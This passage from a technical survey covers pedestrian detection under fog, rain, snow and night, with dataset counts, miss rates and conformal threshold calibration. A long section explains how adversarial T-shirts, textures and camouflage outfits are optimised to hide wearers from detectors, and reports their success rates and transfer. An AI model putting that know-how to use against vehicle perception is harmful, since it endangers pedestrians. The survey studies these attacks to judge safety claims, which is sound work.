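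Improvements can also be smaller on real recordings than on artificially corrupted images. Michaelis and colleagues gained 5.0 points on corrupted Cityscapes images by adding repainted images to the training data. When they did the same with BDD100K and tested on its real recordings, they gained 0.6 points in snow and 1.0 at night. Performance improved each time, but nobody could have predicted the size of the real-world gains from the artificial test.

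A detector's failure on artificially corrupted images is easier to use as evidence than a pass. If people can easily pick out a pedestrian in a lightly fogged image and the detector can't, that is a counterexample to the goal "safe in fog", and anyone who wants to keep the goal has to explain why real fog would be easier for the detector. If the detector passes, engineers still need to test it on recordings from real fog, but they can at least use the artificial results to choose which densities to record first.

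## Tests on images recorded in bad weather and at night

Images recorded in real fog show things that a fog filter may leave out, such as headlights glowing in the haze, drops on the windscreen and pedestrians half hidden under umbrellas. A detector's failure on these images can't be blamed on an unrealistic filter. But the traffic changes along with the weather, and often the street and the camera do too, so the weather may not be the only cause of the failure. Fog and heavy snow are also rare, so the collections are small, and annotators have to label people they can barely see.

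### Where the images come from

*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) contains 100,000 videos of ordinary driving, mainly in the United States, each 40 seconds long and gathered from tens of thousands of drivers. Annotators drew boxes on one frame per video and tagged it with the weather and the time of day. The training images contain 86,047 labelled people. Roughly half of the videos show night driving, but fog hardly appears. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) lists 765 images with snow and only 23 with fog in the smaller part of BDD100K that has a label for every pixel.

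For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues recorded several days of video in bad weather and at night in Switzerland, kept only the parts where the fog, rain, snow or darkness was intense, and picked about 1,000 images for each condition. They also drove every route again on a clear day and used GPS to pair each image with a clear view of the same place.

Annotators first labelled whatever they could identify in the bad-weather image, then used those clear views and the original video to fill in the rest. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image on average. The clear image works well for kerbs and buildings, but a pedestrian who crossed the road in the fog is gone by the time it is recorded, so only the video can reveal someone the annotator missed. If the annotator and the detector both fail to find a person, this doesn't count as a miss, which makes detectors look better in dense fog than they are. Strong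 fog filters cause the opposite error and make detectors look worse than they are.

Kenk and Hassaballah (2020) built *DAWN* by searching Google and Bing for words such as "foggy" and "sandstorm" and selecting 1,000 traffic photographs, rather than recording images from a car. The photographs cover several countries and some extreme weather, but they come from many different cameras, and people chose them because they looked like bad weather. DAWN is mainly a vehicle dataset, and only 6% of its 7,845 bounding boxes contain people, including cyclists.

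| Collection | Condition | Images | Labelled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | Clear day, training | 12,424 | 16,784 |
| BDD100K | Clear day, test | 3,563 | 4,242 |
| ACDC | Fog | 490 | 238 |
| ACDC | Rain | 1,661 | 1,826 |
| ACDC | Snow | 496 | 778 |
| ACDC | Night | 487 | 829 |
| DAWN | Fog, rain, snow and sand together | 1,000 | about 476 |

The BDD100K and ACDC counts come from *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026), which tested five detectors on these images. Its ACDC rain count is puzzling because the original dataset has only 1,000 rain images, half of them with public labels. The other three ACDC counts are consistent with the roughly 500 images per condition that have public labels.

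A test with 238 people in fog can't show that a detector's miss rate is very low. Even if the detector found all of them, the result would rule out only miss rates above about 1.3% at 95% confidence. Many of the 238 are probably far away or partly hidden. In the test set of Feifel and colleagues, about 14% of people were both clearly visible and within stopping distance. The same share here would leave 33 people, and finding all 33 would rule out only miss rates above about 9%. These calculations also treat the people as independent, which probably makes the limits too low. Sakaridis and colleagues spaced their images at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart, but several days of driving may include only a few different fog conditions.

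The table also shows that place and traffic change along with the weather. ACDC has 0.5 people per image in fog and 1.7 at night, so people are more likely to hide one another in the night scenes. The camera was in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. A comparison between fog and night therefore also includes the effect of looking through glass.

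### Five detectors trained only on clear days

Mahin and colleagues trained their detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and then tested them on ACDC without further training. This measures how well a detector performs in conditions missing from its training data. It is a hard test, since a carmaker would normally include bad weather in that data.

The first column of figures gives AP for people at an IoU of 0.5 on clear BDD100K images, and the other columns give the percentage of that score lost on ACDC.

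| Detector | AP for people, clear day | Loss in fog | Loss in rain | Loss in snow | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 53.2 | 13% | 27% | 9% | 42% |
| YOLOv8m | 62.7 | 10% | 24% | 11% | 35% |
| YOLO11m | 63.9 | 10% | 24% | 10% | 35% |
| Faster R-CNN | 49.5 | 9% | 21% | 4% | 37% |
| DETR | 18.7 | 11% | 27% | 1% | 49% |

Night was the worst condition for every detector. The best of them, YOLO11m, dropped from 63.9 to 41.8.

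Mahin and colleagues also report recall, and subtracting it from 100% gives the miss rate. YOLO11m missed 45% of labelled people on clear days and 64% at night. YOLOv8n, the smallest of the five models, missed 55% and 75%. These rates cover all labelled people, including distant ones, so they don't mean that a car would fail to detect three out of four pedestrians in its path. Mahin and colleagues also don't state the confidence threshold they used, which makes the rates hard to use in a bounded claim.

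The three YOLO detectors made more errors at night than on clear days, and almost all of the extra errors were missed people. Of the boxes that these detectors labeled as people, 69% to 75% were correct on clear days and 73% to 78% at night. A carmaker that checked only whether the reported boxes were correct would therefore not notice the extra misses.

Good calibration can also hide missed pedestrians. Mahin and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, which compares a detector's confidence scores with the share of its boxes that are correct. The error is low if, for example, about 70% of the boxes with a score of 0.7 are correct. YOLOv8m's error fell from 0.020 on clear days to 0.014 at night, so its scores became slightly more reliable, even though its miss rate for people rose from 46% to 68%. The measure covers only the boxes that the detector reports, so it doesn't count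 missed pedestrians.

The study's headline figure, a drop of 62.9% at night, is for DETR and is an average over cars, buses, trucks and people, each with equal weight. ACDC's night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, so these 79 vehicles determine half of the score. DETR was also by far the weakest detector in clear weather, with an AP of 18.7 for people, and that version is too inaccurate for use in a car. The other four detectors lost 35% to 42% on people, which is a better guide to pedestrian detection at night.

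Even those losses are only partly due to darkness, because the country, the camera and the annotators changed along with the weather when the detectors moved from BDD100K to ACDC. Averaged over the four classes, YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog (68.8) than on clear days (68.2), and its score for cars was higher in snow than in clear weather. Fog and snow don't make objects easier to detect, so something else about the ACDC scenes probably does. If it also makes people easier to detect, bad weather harms pedestrian detection more than the table indicates. The paper's formula hides such cases by recording every improvement as a loss of 0%.

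Testing the detectors on the clear images of the same Swiss routes would have helped Mahin and colleagues estimate how much of the loss each kind of weather causes, but those images would have needed labels. Without that comparison, the study is only weak evidence about the size of each effect, though it is good evidence that detectors trained only on clear days are unsuitable for night driving.

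The study's ranking of detectors can also be misleading, because its robustness index divides the average score on ACDC by the clear score and so has the same weakness as relative performance under corruption. Faster R-CNN ranks first with 0.80, ahead of YOLO11m with 0.75, although YOLO11m had the higher average score in all four conditions.

### Comparing day and night within one collection

A cleaner comparison takes its day and night images from the same dataset. George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, using EuroCity Persons, the 31-city dataset of Braun and colleagues. They trained two detectors on daytime images and tested them on day and night images. They then trained both detectors further on 4,000 real night images and repeated the night test. The table gives log-average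 miss rates, first for the "reasonable" subset, which excludes very small and heavily occluded pedestrians, and then for all pedestrians.

| Detector | Training | Test | Reasonable | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | Day | Day | 4% | 14% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | Day | Night | 11% | 20% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | Day, then night | Night | 7% | 14% |
| YOLO26x | Day | Day | 4% | 15% |
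| YOLO26x | Day | Night | 10% | 19% |
| YOLO26x | Day, then night | Night | 7% | 16% |

For people who were easy enough to see, darkness multiplied the miss rate by at least 2.5. About half of the increase disappeared after training on night images, which suggests that that half came from unfamiliarity with such images. The rest may be due to the low contrast and blur of night images, or training on more of them might reduce it further. For partly hidden people, the miss rate rose most with YOLO26x, from 22% to 36%, and was still 28% after the extra training.

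Yu and colleagues got less encouraging results from a similar training experiment on BDD100K. Their Faster R-CNN, trained on 30,000 daytime images, scored an AP of 30.6 by day and 23.6 at other times. Training it on the same number of images from night, dawn and dusk raised its AP at those times only to 25.3, and training it on a random mix gave 26.0. The experiment covers ten kinds of object and uses a score that also penalizes loosely fitting boxes, so it doesn't contradict the pedestrian results. But it does suggest that night images alone won't restore a detector's daytime performance.

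With an IoU of 0.5, the Faster R-CNN of Yu and colleagues lost 18% of its AP outside daytime. The one that Mahin and colleagues moved to ACDC lost 50% at night. Some of that 50% may come from the change of image collection, so it would be rash to attribute all of it to darkness. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of changing collections, because the figures cover different classes and dusk is easier than night.

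Tests on real night images can also show which artificial ones are worth training on. George and colleagues used three image generators to turn 4,266 daytime images into artificial night scenes and trained Cascade Mask R-CNN on each set. Their own generator, designed to keep pedestrians intact, lowered the reasonable miss rate on real night images from 11% to 9%. The other two raised it to 14% and 28%. CycleGAN-Turbo, one of those two, produced images that were closer to real night images than a competing generator's by a standard measure of appearance, but training on them still made the detector worse. Adding about 850 real night images to the best artificial set brought the miss rate to 8%.

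There are larger collections of pedestrian images taken at night, such as NightOwls. It has 279,000 images from a vehicle camera in seven cities in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, according to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025). George and colleagues decided not to use it because it has no daytime images, so a comparison with day would again mix the effect of darkness with the effect of changing collections. A tester needs daytime images to measure the loss caused by night, but not to support a claim about the miss rate at night.

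### A miss budget for each kind of weather

An engineer cannot tell from these results which confidence threshold to use in fog or at night. Taylor and colleagues addressed this with conformal risk control, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues' *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). For each kind of weather, the method picks the highest threshold for which (n × R + 1) / (n + 1) is at most the miss budget α, where R is the mean loss over n calibration images. The loss for one image is the share of its labelled objects that the detector misses.

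With 200 images and a budget of 0.2, the condition becomes

(200 × R + 1) / 201 ≤ 0.2, so R ≤ (40.2 − 1) / 200 = 0.196

The engineer lowers the threshold until the detector misses at most 19.6% of objects on the calibration images. This leaves 0.4 percentage points below the 20% limit to cover uncertainty about the next image. With 20 calibration images, the detector could miss at most 16% of objects on them. A small collection therefore requires a lower threshold, which lets more false boxes through.

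On DAWN, Taylor and colleagues randomly split the images from each condition in half 200 times, setting that condition's threshold on one half and testing it on the other. These thresholds gave the miss rates of 18.8% to 19.4% reported earlier. The single threshold for all weather had a miss rate of 25.1% in fog and exceeded the budget there in 98% of the splits. At night on BDD100K, the miss rate also stayed within the budget, but only with 43 to 117 false positives per image.

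The success on DAWN was practically guaranteed mathematically, because both halves of the data came from the same shuffled photographs. Each condition had 187 to 256 usable images, so each calibration half had roughly 90 to 130. For halves of that size, the formula allows a mean loss of about 0.191 to 0.194, which is close to what the other halves showed. The result confirms that the method works as intended, but it doesn't test the method in new fog.

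All of these figures cover every class of object, which is a serious problem for a claim about pedestrians. People make up only 6% of the boxes in DAWN, so a detector that found nearly all the vehicles could miss every person and still miss only about 6% of all objects, well within the 20% budget. The exact effect depends on how the people are spread over the images, because the loss is an average of shares per image. A pedestrian claim would need a separate budget for people, with its own calibration images, and DAWN's 476 people in four kinds of weather are not many to calibrate with.

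The budget also has a lower limit. Taylor and colleagues kept boxes with scores as low as 0.001, and 11% to 18% of objects still had no matching box. No threshold can recover an object that the detector never proposes, so an engineer could not meet a 10% budget on those images, however many false alarms they accepted. They would need a better detector or another sensor.

Separate thresholds only move the detector along the trade-off between misses and false alarms. When Taylor and colleagues weighted both kinds of error, the weighted total with a separate threshold for each kind of weather was between 0.98 and 1.03 times the total with one threshold, so there was practically no gain. A budget per condition is still useful because it supports a claim per condition, which suits a safety case with one sub-goal for each kind of weather in the ODD.

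### When the next fog is different

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration images and the next image could swap places without changing the probabilities. If someone shuffled the next image in with the 200 calibration images, it would be equally likely to be any of the 201. Its expected loss is therefore the average loss over all 201, which the formula keeps within the budget.

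The detector's own training data don't have to resemble the new images. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, used a related method to enlarge boxes until they contained the whole object in at least 60% of cases. They trained a detector on BDD100K and applied it to another driving dataset, CODA, where it was less accurate. Because they recalibrated on CODA images, the enlarged boxes still contained the object in 72% of cases, compared with 74% on BDD100K. This guarantee covers only objects that the detector has found, not missed pedestrians. The hard part for a carmaker is getting labelled images from the new conditions before the car drives in them.

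Persistent weather adds to the difficulty, because a car may stay in the same fog for half an hour. Suppose 90% of the calibration images show light fog, in which the detector misses 15% of people, and 10% show dense fog, in which it misses 60%. The average miss rate is 19.5%, which is within the limit for a large calibration set. But if a car drives in dense fog for a whole journey, its detector misses 60% of people throughout. The guarantee still holds because it covers only the average over all foggy images. An engineer can calibrate light and dense fog separately, but each group then needs its own images.

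Angelopoulos and colleagues also worked out what remains of the guarantee when the new images come from a different distribution. For a loss between 0 and 1, the limit becomes

expected loss ≤ α + Σ TV(calibration image i, new image)

where the sum runs over all n calibration images. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. With 200 images and a budget of 0.2, a distance of only 0.004 for each image raises the limit to 0.2 + 200 × 0.004 = 1, which allows the detector to miss everything. The real miss rate may be much lower than this worst case, but the formula no longer proves it. If an engineer knows how much more common each kind of image is on the road than in the calibration set, a weighted version of the method can restore the guarantee. For fog, that would mean knowing the distribution of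 densities on the car's future routes.

Taylor and colleagues trained a second model on BDD100K to estimate the probability that each of YOLOv8x's boxes is real, but its calibration did not carry over to fog. In DAWN's fog images, around 17% of the boxes with an estimated probability of about 9% were real. A rule that discards boxes below 9% would therefore remove some that it should keep.

Even when the images meet the assumption, the loss at a given threshold can exceed the limit by chance. In a medical example with 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated the random split 1,000 times. The average loss was 9.87%, but its standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many of the splits exceeded the limit. With the roughly 100 images per condition that DAWN allows, the spread would probably be wider. A safety case that needs 95% confidence in the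 threshold installed in the car has to leave an extra margin.

A car can use its fog threshold only if it can detect fog. Taylor and colleagues could read the weather from DAWN's labels, but their estimators failed to isolate fog from the camera image alone. Yu and colleagues trained a network to predict the tags in BDD100K, and its average accuracy was about 50% to 60% for weather and scene type. Night is easier to identify because the car can use a clock and a light sensor.

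The DAWN figures show roughly how reliably a car would have to recognise fog. Suppose it misses 19.4% of objects when it recognises fog, and 25.1% when it doesn't and falls back on the single threshold for all weather. To keep its average miss rate in foggy images within 20%, it has to recognise fog in at least 89% of them, assuming its mistakes are no more common in the scenes where people are hardest to see. A car that always used its lowest threshold wouldn't need to recognise the weather, but it would produce the extra false boxes on clear days too.

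## Experiments with printed patches and clothing

To test patterns designed to defeat a pedestrian detector, researchers print them, wear them in front of a camera and count the frames in which the detector misses the wearer. The share of frames missed is the attack success rate (ASR). Published rates for printed patterns range from below 20% to above 90%, partly because some patterns work better than others and partly because studies use different detectors, distances and counting rules.

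### How a pattern is optimised

An attacker with a copy of the detector can calculate how its score for a person would change if any point on that person's shirt had a slightly different colour. A program changes the colours in the direction that lowers the score, recalculates and repeats this many times. A pattern tuned to a single photograph would stop working as soon as the wearer moved. The program therefore lowers an average over many images and many simulated changes in angle, size, light and the folds of the cloth:

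quantity to minimise = average, over images and simulated conditions, of the highest score of any box on the person

If no score in a frame reaches the confidence threshold, the detector outputs no person detections. The detector does not change, and people can still see the wearer clearly.

### From a cardboard patch to camouflage clothing

In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé showed that a person could hide from the detector YOLOv2 by holding up cardboard with a printed patch. Unlike cardboard, a shirt folds as its wearer walks. To account for this, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, filmed people walking in shirts printed with a chessboard, used the distorted squares to work out how the cloth moved, and included those distortions when simulating the patch on a shirt.

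They then compared three patterns on white T-shirts. They made one by running the code of Thys and colleagues on the new training videos, and designed the other two themselves, one with the simulated folds and one without. The table gives the share of frames in which YOLOv2 missed the wearer at a confidence threshold of 0.7.

| Pattern on the T-shirt | Indoors | Outdoors | New places and people | Average |
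|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 19% | 17% | 17% | 18% |
| New design without simulated folds | 39% | 36% | 34% | 37% |
| New design with simulated folds | 64% | 47% | 59% | 57% |

The older patch did badly partly because its designers meant it for cardboard. Faster R-CNN was harder to fool than YOLOv2, but it still missed the wearer of the most effective shirt in 47% of frames. At this threshold, both detectors found over 97% of people in normal clothes, so ordinary misses explain little of these results.

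The shirt worked well only within about 20 degrees of a frontal view and up to 4 metres from the camera. Beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. When the wearer sat down, which hid part of the shirt, the rate fell to 32%.

Patterns' success in digital tests also did not reliably predict their success in print. Xu and colleagues found that their sharpest pattern hid people in 82% of digitally edited frames but only 51% of real ones. The rate for a smoother pattern fell less, from 74% to 57%, probably because the camera lost less of its detail.

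A patch on the chest does little when the camera is to one side. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with a repeating texture, designed so that any large enough piece of the cloth would work. Three people wore it 2 metres from a camera and slowly turned through a full circle, once indoors and once outdoors, which gave 192 frames per garment. Averaged over nine confidence thresholds, the attack success rate (ASR) was 74% against YOLOv2 and 93% against Faster R-CNN, compared with 9% and 0% for a texture of random colours.

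Attacks succeeded much more often when more cloth was visible. Against YOLOv2, a dress had an attack success rate of 89%, compared with 29% for a skirt. A T-shirt's rate fell from 79% at 1.6 metres to 26% at 7 metres.

These textures were garish. To make them look more like ordinary clothes, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, restricted the pattern to blotches in a few camouflage colours. Ninety-three people rated its naturalness at 4.89 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.05 and 6.08 for two common textures. Three people wearing the printed shirt and trousers turned through a full circle 3 metres from the camera, and Faster R-CNN missed them in 86% of 192 frames. It missed nobody in random camouflage, and it missed people in only 19% of frames when they wore a version optimised without simulating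 the movement of the cloth.

### Patterns made for a different detector

All the success rates so far come from attackers who had a copy of the detector. Someone who wants to fool a car may not have a copy, and would then have to optimise a pattern against another detector and hope that it also works on the car's. In the digital tests of Xu and colleagues, patterns transferred poorly between YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, with success rates of 10% to 13%.

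Hu, Huang and colleagues used real garments to test how well the textures transferred between detectors, with the same three people wearing them and turning full circle. Each row in the table is a texture, and each column is a detector tested on people wearing that texture.

| Texture made for | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 74% | 53% | 0% | 18% |
| YOLOv3 | 52% | 70% | 1% | 45% |
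| Faster R-CNN | 62% | 24% | 93% | 90% |
| Mask R-CNN | 55% | 36% | 87% | 84% |

Whether a texture works against another detector depends on which detector it was made for. The texture made for Faster R-CNN also hid its wearers from YOLOv2 in most of the results, but the one made for YOLOv2 was useless against Faster R-CNN. A carmaker therefore can't rely on keeping its detector secret, and testing the detector with a pattern made for YOLOv2 doesn't show that it resists patterns made for other detectors.

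An attacker can also target several detectors with one pattern. Xu and colleagues optimised a T-shirt pattern against whichever of two detectors was harder to fool at the time. In digital tests, it hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 53% of frames and from Faster R-CNN in 47%, compared with 74% and 61% for patterns made for each detector alone.

More recent patterns transfer to more detectors. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) present TriPatch, a patch optimised to lower the score, push boxes away from the person and interfere with non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. They pasted patches into photographs and tested every pairing of eight detectors, from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN.

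Each detector's output on the unaltered photographs was counted as an AP of 100%. The patches reduced AP to 45% or less for every pairing of the detector a patch was made for and the detector it was tested on. When these were the same detector, AP on the INRIA pedestrian photographs fell to between 0.9% and 28.4%. The text and the table headings are inconsistent about which detector in each pair was the target, so the direction of transfer is unclear. AP also does not give a miss rate.

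Yan and colleagues also printed a patch 24 centimetres square. They tested it at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, from the front and from 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials per combination. These distances are more like those of a camera at a door than of one in a moving car. They describe the success rates as high and plot them in a chart, but they do not state in the text which detector they used or how many people wore the patch.

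### Whole outfits and whole videos

Since a car can tolerate scattered misses, an attacker has to hide the wearer in frame after frame. Zhou, Chan and colleagues therefore optimised a shirt, trousers and hat over entire walking sequences in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025), with extra weight on the frames where the detector was most confident. They filmed the printed outfit from all sides in 48 short videos of about 180 frames each, but don't state how many people wore it. The camera was 2.5 to 3 metres high and looked down steeply at a person who started 3 metres away.

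On average, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86.2% of a video's frames. In 19 of the 48 videos (39.6%), it never detected the wearer. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing the wearer in all 180 frames of a video would be 0.862¹⁸⁰, or less than one in a hundred billion. The misses therefore come in long runs. A single detection in three seconds may not help much, since tracking software can dismiss it as noise.

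An attack success rate (ASR) averaged over frames can conceal that the detector still finds the wearer in part of a video. An outfit that Zhou and colleagues optimised for single frames had an ASR of 71.3%, but it hid its wearer throughout only 2 of 48 videos. Leaving out the hat lowered the ASR to 61.7%.

The full outfit, made for YOLOv3, also hid its wearer from four other detectors in 62.8% to 84.1% of frames. These figures may include many misses that the outfit didn't cause, because the comparison has no control in normal clothes and detectors often miss people seen from above. In the digital tests, the success rates of all four earlier attacks rose as the camera's elevation angle increased from 40 to 70 degrees, in one case from 7% to 53%. There is no obvious reason for an attack to work better when less of the clothing is visible, so part of that rise probably comes from people who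 would have been hard to detect anyway.

In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) built camouflage for a whole outfit from small tiles, optimising both the tiles and their arrangement. On computer-generated images, the outfit's attack success rate (ASR) was 97.5% against YOLOv5 and 86.2% on average across several detectors. A version made for YOLOv8 transferred to YOLOv5 (75.8%), YOLO26 (63.2%) and FCOS (97.2%). With printed clothing, the ASR was above 90% at most angles around the wearer, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The main text doesn't give the number of wearers, the distance or the number of frames for this test.

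| Printed pattern | Detector | Wearers | Distance and angles | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt, 2020 | YOLOv2 | One per video, total not stated | Walking, best within 4 m and 20° | 57% |
| Repeating texture, 2022 | YOLOv2 | 3 | 2 m, full circle | 74% |
| Repeating texture, 2022 | Faster R-CNN | 3 | 2 m, full circle | 93% |
| Camouflage, 2023 | Faster R-CNN | 3 | 3 m, full circle | 86% |
| Shirt, trousers and hat, 2025 | YOLOv3 | Not stated | From 3 m, full circle, seen from above | 86% |
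| TriPatch, 24 cm, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 0.5 to 1.5 m, up to 30° | In a chart only |
| AdvTiles outfit, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Full circle, distance not stated | Above 90% at most angles |

### Why the success rates can't be compared

The table's last column mixes several different quantities, so the attackers' progress may not be as steady as it appears. Later papers use three of the designs for comparison, and the designs' scores in digital tests differ greatly between papers. The figures below come from Hu, Chu and colleagues (Faster R-CNN), Zhou and colleagues (YOLOv3) and Wang and colleagues (YOLOv5). The first and last columns below use versions of the older patterns that repeat across the whole garment.

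| Design | Faster R-CNN, 2023 | YOLOv3, 2025 | YOLOv5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch by Thys and colleagues | 72% | – | 62% |
| Repeating texture | 22% | 81% | 97% |
| Camouflage | 99% | 41% | 74% |

Even the ranking of the patterns differs between papers. Camouflage beats the repeating texture by 77 percentage points in one paper and loses to it by 40 in another. The papers used different detectors and camera angles. Zhou and colleagues looked down on their simulated wearers at an angle of at least 40 degrees, whereas the camouflage's designers had tested it with a camera at about head height.

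The threshold also has a large effect. Xu and colleagues used 0.7; Hu, Chu and colleagues used 0.5; and Zhou and colleagues used 0.3. A higher threshold gives the same garment a higher ASR. Hu, Huang and colleagues averaged over thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, which avoids picking a favourable one, but the average is hard to interpret. If the detector gave the wearer a score of 0.25 in every frame, it would miss the wearer at seven of the nine thresholds, for an average ASR of 78%, but a car with a threshold of 0.2 would detect the wearer in every frame.

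The matching rule can matter even more. Hu, Chu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on the repeating texture, ran their digital test of Faster R-CNN with the usual IoU of 0.5 and with more lenient limits:

| IoU needed for a match | ASR of repeating texture | ASR of camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.98% | 99.52% |
| 0.3 | 87.05% | 99.40% |
| 0.1 | 21.73% | 99.21% |
| 0.01 | 1.44% | 95.18% |

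The detector found almost everyone wearing the repeating texture, but the boxes it drew were the wrong size or slightly out of place. It drew almost no boxes around people wearing camouflage. The usual scoring rule counts a badly fitting box as a miss, so the two garments look equally effective under it.

In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the carmaker Changan, make the same objection with cars in mind. They argue that a box around only a pedestrian's upper body would still make a car slow down, so testers shouldn't count an attack as successful if the detector still draws such a box. They show images in which AP falls almost to zero although the detector has put at least one box on every person.

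The argument is persuasive for a car that brakes for any box in its path. But a car that estimates distance from the box's size or lower edge might overestimate the distance to the person. A badly placed box can therefore still be dangerous, and its effect has to be tested with the rest of the braking system.

Cao and colleagues propose a "practical attack success rate", which counts an attack as successful only if no reported box touches the pedestrian's true box. This can be too strict in a crowd, where a box on a neighbour may overlap the missed person and make the attack look like a failure. They also count an image as a success if even one person in it disappears. If a patch hides each of three people in an image independently with a probability of 20%, at least one disappears in 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of such images.

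The practical rate can therefore be higher than the ordinary ASR. Cao and colleagues used an earlier method, T-SEA, to make patches against YOLOv3 and pasted them into images from seven driving datasets. The average practical rate was 50.6%, and the ordinary ASR was 46.2%. Their own method raised the two rates to 56.0% and 52.9%. The figures are useful because the images come from cars and the attacker had optimised the patch only on ordinary photographs of lower resolution. But these tests did not involve printing the patch or photographing it from a car.

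Results also depend on which frames are tested and how they are processed. Hu, Huang and colleagues halved the size of their video frames before giving them to YOLOv3, because the people in them were larger than those the pattern worked best on. They disclose this, but a car's software wouldn't resize frames to suit an attack. Side views usually lower the ASR, so a test limited to frontal views will usually report a higher ASR than one that covers a full turn.

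Finally, an ASR can include people whom the detector would have missed anyway. Wang and colleagues report figures for random camouflage that nobody had optimised, which makes the size of this effect visible:

| Distance (digital test) | Random camouflage | Patch by Thys and colleagues | AdvTiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 16.8% | 1.4% | 95.9% |
| 6 m | 30.1% | 13.9% | 93.0% |
| 9 m | 32.2% | 28.1% | 60.8% |

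The old patch appears to become 20 times as effective with distance. In fact it never does better than random camouflage, and people simply become harder to detect as they get smaller. A fairer measure of an attack is the share of people it hides among those whom the detector would otherwise have found:

net effect = (ASR − misses without attack) / (1 − misses without attack)

Relative to random camouflage, the net effect of AdvTiles is about 95% at 3 metres and 42% at 9 metres, assuming that it also hides everyone the detector would have missed in random camouflage. This baseline also depends on the angle. From one side, the detector missed 49.3% of people in random camouflage, so an ASR of 50% from there would be almost no better than the baseline.

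### Stopping distance and bad weather

Even 9 metres is far less than the 22 metres that Feifel and colleagues calculated for stopping on a slippery road. Through the same camera, a 24-centimetre patch at 1.5 metres looks as wide as a 3.5-metre patch would at 22 metres. An outfit filmed at 3 metres looks about seven times as wide as it would at 22 metres. A longer lens or a sensor with more pixels would reduce the difference, but the printed garments' success rates can't be assumed to apply to a car that still has room to stop.

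This is a gap in the evidence and may not be a lasting limit on attackers. Cao and colleagues describe an attack optimised to work over varying distances. A person can also step out from between parked cars a few metres ahead. At that distance a car may be unable to stop in time, but early detection can still reduce its speed at impact.

Bad weather could make a pattern either more or less effective. Fog lowers the detector's score for everyone, so a smaller further reduction is enough to hide the wearer, but it also fades the pattern. In the haze model with a visibility of about 150 metres, the pattern keeps 94% of its contrast at 3 metres and 64% at 22 metres. A close-range test in fog would therefore be a poor guide to how well the pattern works at the distance where a car has to start braking.

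Detectors need to be tested with patches and bad weather together, because separate tests don't show how the two effects combine. In an invented example, a pedestrian normally scores 0.9 and the detection threshold is 0.35. Fog lowers the score by 0.3 and a patch lowers it by 0.4, so the detector finds the person in fog (0.6) and with the patch (0.5). If the effects add up, a person with the patch in fog scores 0.2 and the detector misses them. If fog halves the effect of the patch, the score is 0.4 and the detector still finds the person.

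Wang and colleagues come closest to testing adversarial clothing in bad weather. They placed a computer-generated person in front of 912 street scenes from the driving dataset nuScenes, each in sunny, rainy, dusk and night versions. They report a single attack success rate across all four conditions, so the results don't show whether rain or darkness helps the attack. Their method also adds the person to a background that already contains the weather, so it doesn't reproduce the rain or mist between the camera and the clothing.

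Combining patches with fog complicates a safety argument because an attacker can wait for a foggy evening, however rare fog is. If patches do work better in fog, the miss rate in fog is the relevant one.

### What one working pattern proves

For all these problems, a printed pattern that works is strong evidence of a particular kind. It proves that the failure exists outside a computer, with real ink, cloth and camera noise. It also sets a lower limit on the worst case:

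worst miss rate within the threat model ≥ miss rate with the tested pattern

The inequality holds because the tested pattern is one the attacker could use. A better attack can only raise the limit. But the limit applies only to the detector and conditions in the test. The camouflage result is for Faster R-CNN at 3 metres, so a carmaker with a different detector would have to repeat the experiment.

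The lower limit is itself an estimate, based on 165 misses in 192 frames (an ASR of 86%). If the frames were independent, we could say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 81%. But they come from six videos of three people of similar age and height. Even if the clothing worked perfectly on all three, we could say with the same confidence only that it works on at least 37% of similar people (0.37³ is about 0.05). The experiment refutes the claim that nobody can hide from this detector, but it gives a poor estimate of how many people could.

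To refute a robustness claim, a printed pattern also has to fall within the claim's threat model. A full outfit that hides its wearer from the detector doesn't refute a claim about chest patches up to 40 centimetres square, but a 24-centimetre patch could if it was tested at a distance the claim covers.

A low ASR gives no such certainty, because the inequality sets no upper limit. Xu and colleagues measured an ASR of 17% outdoors with the older patch, but a better pattern reached 47% in the same experiment, with the same detector and threshold. An engineer who saw only the first result could have concluded that YOLOv2 was fairly resistant to printed T-shirts.

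## Defences against patches and mathematical guarantees

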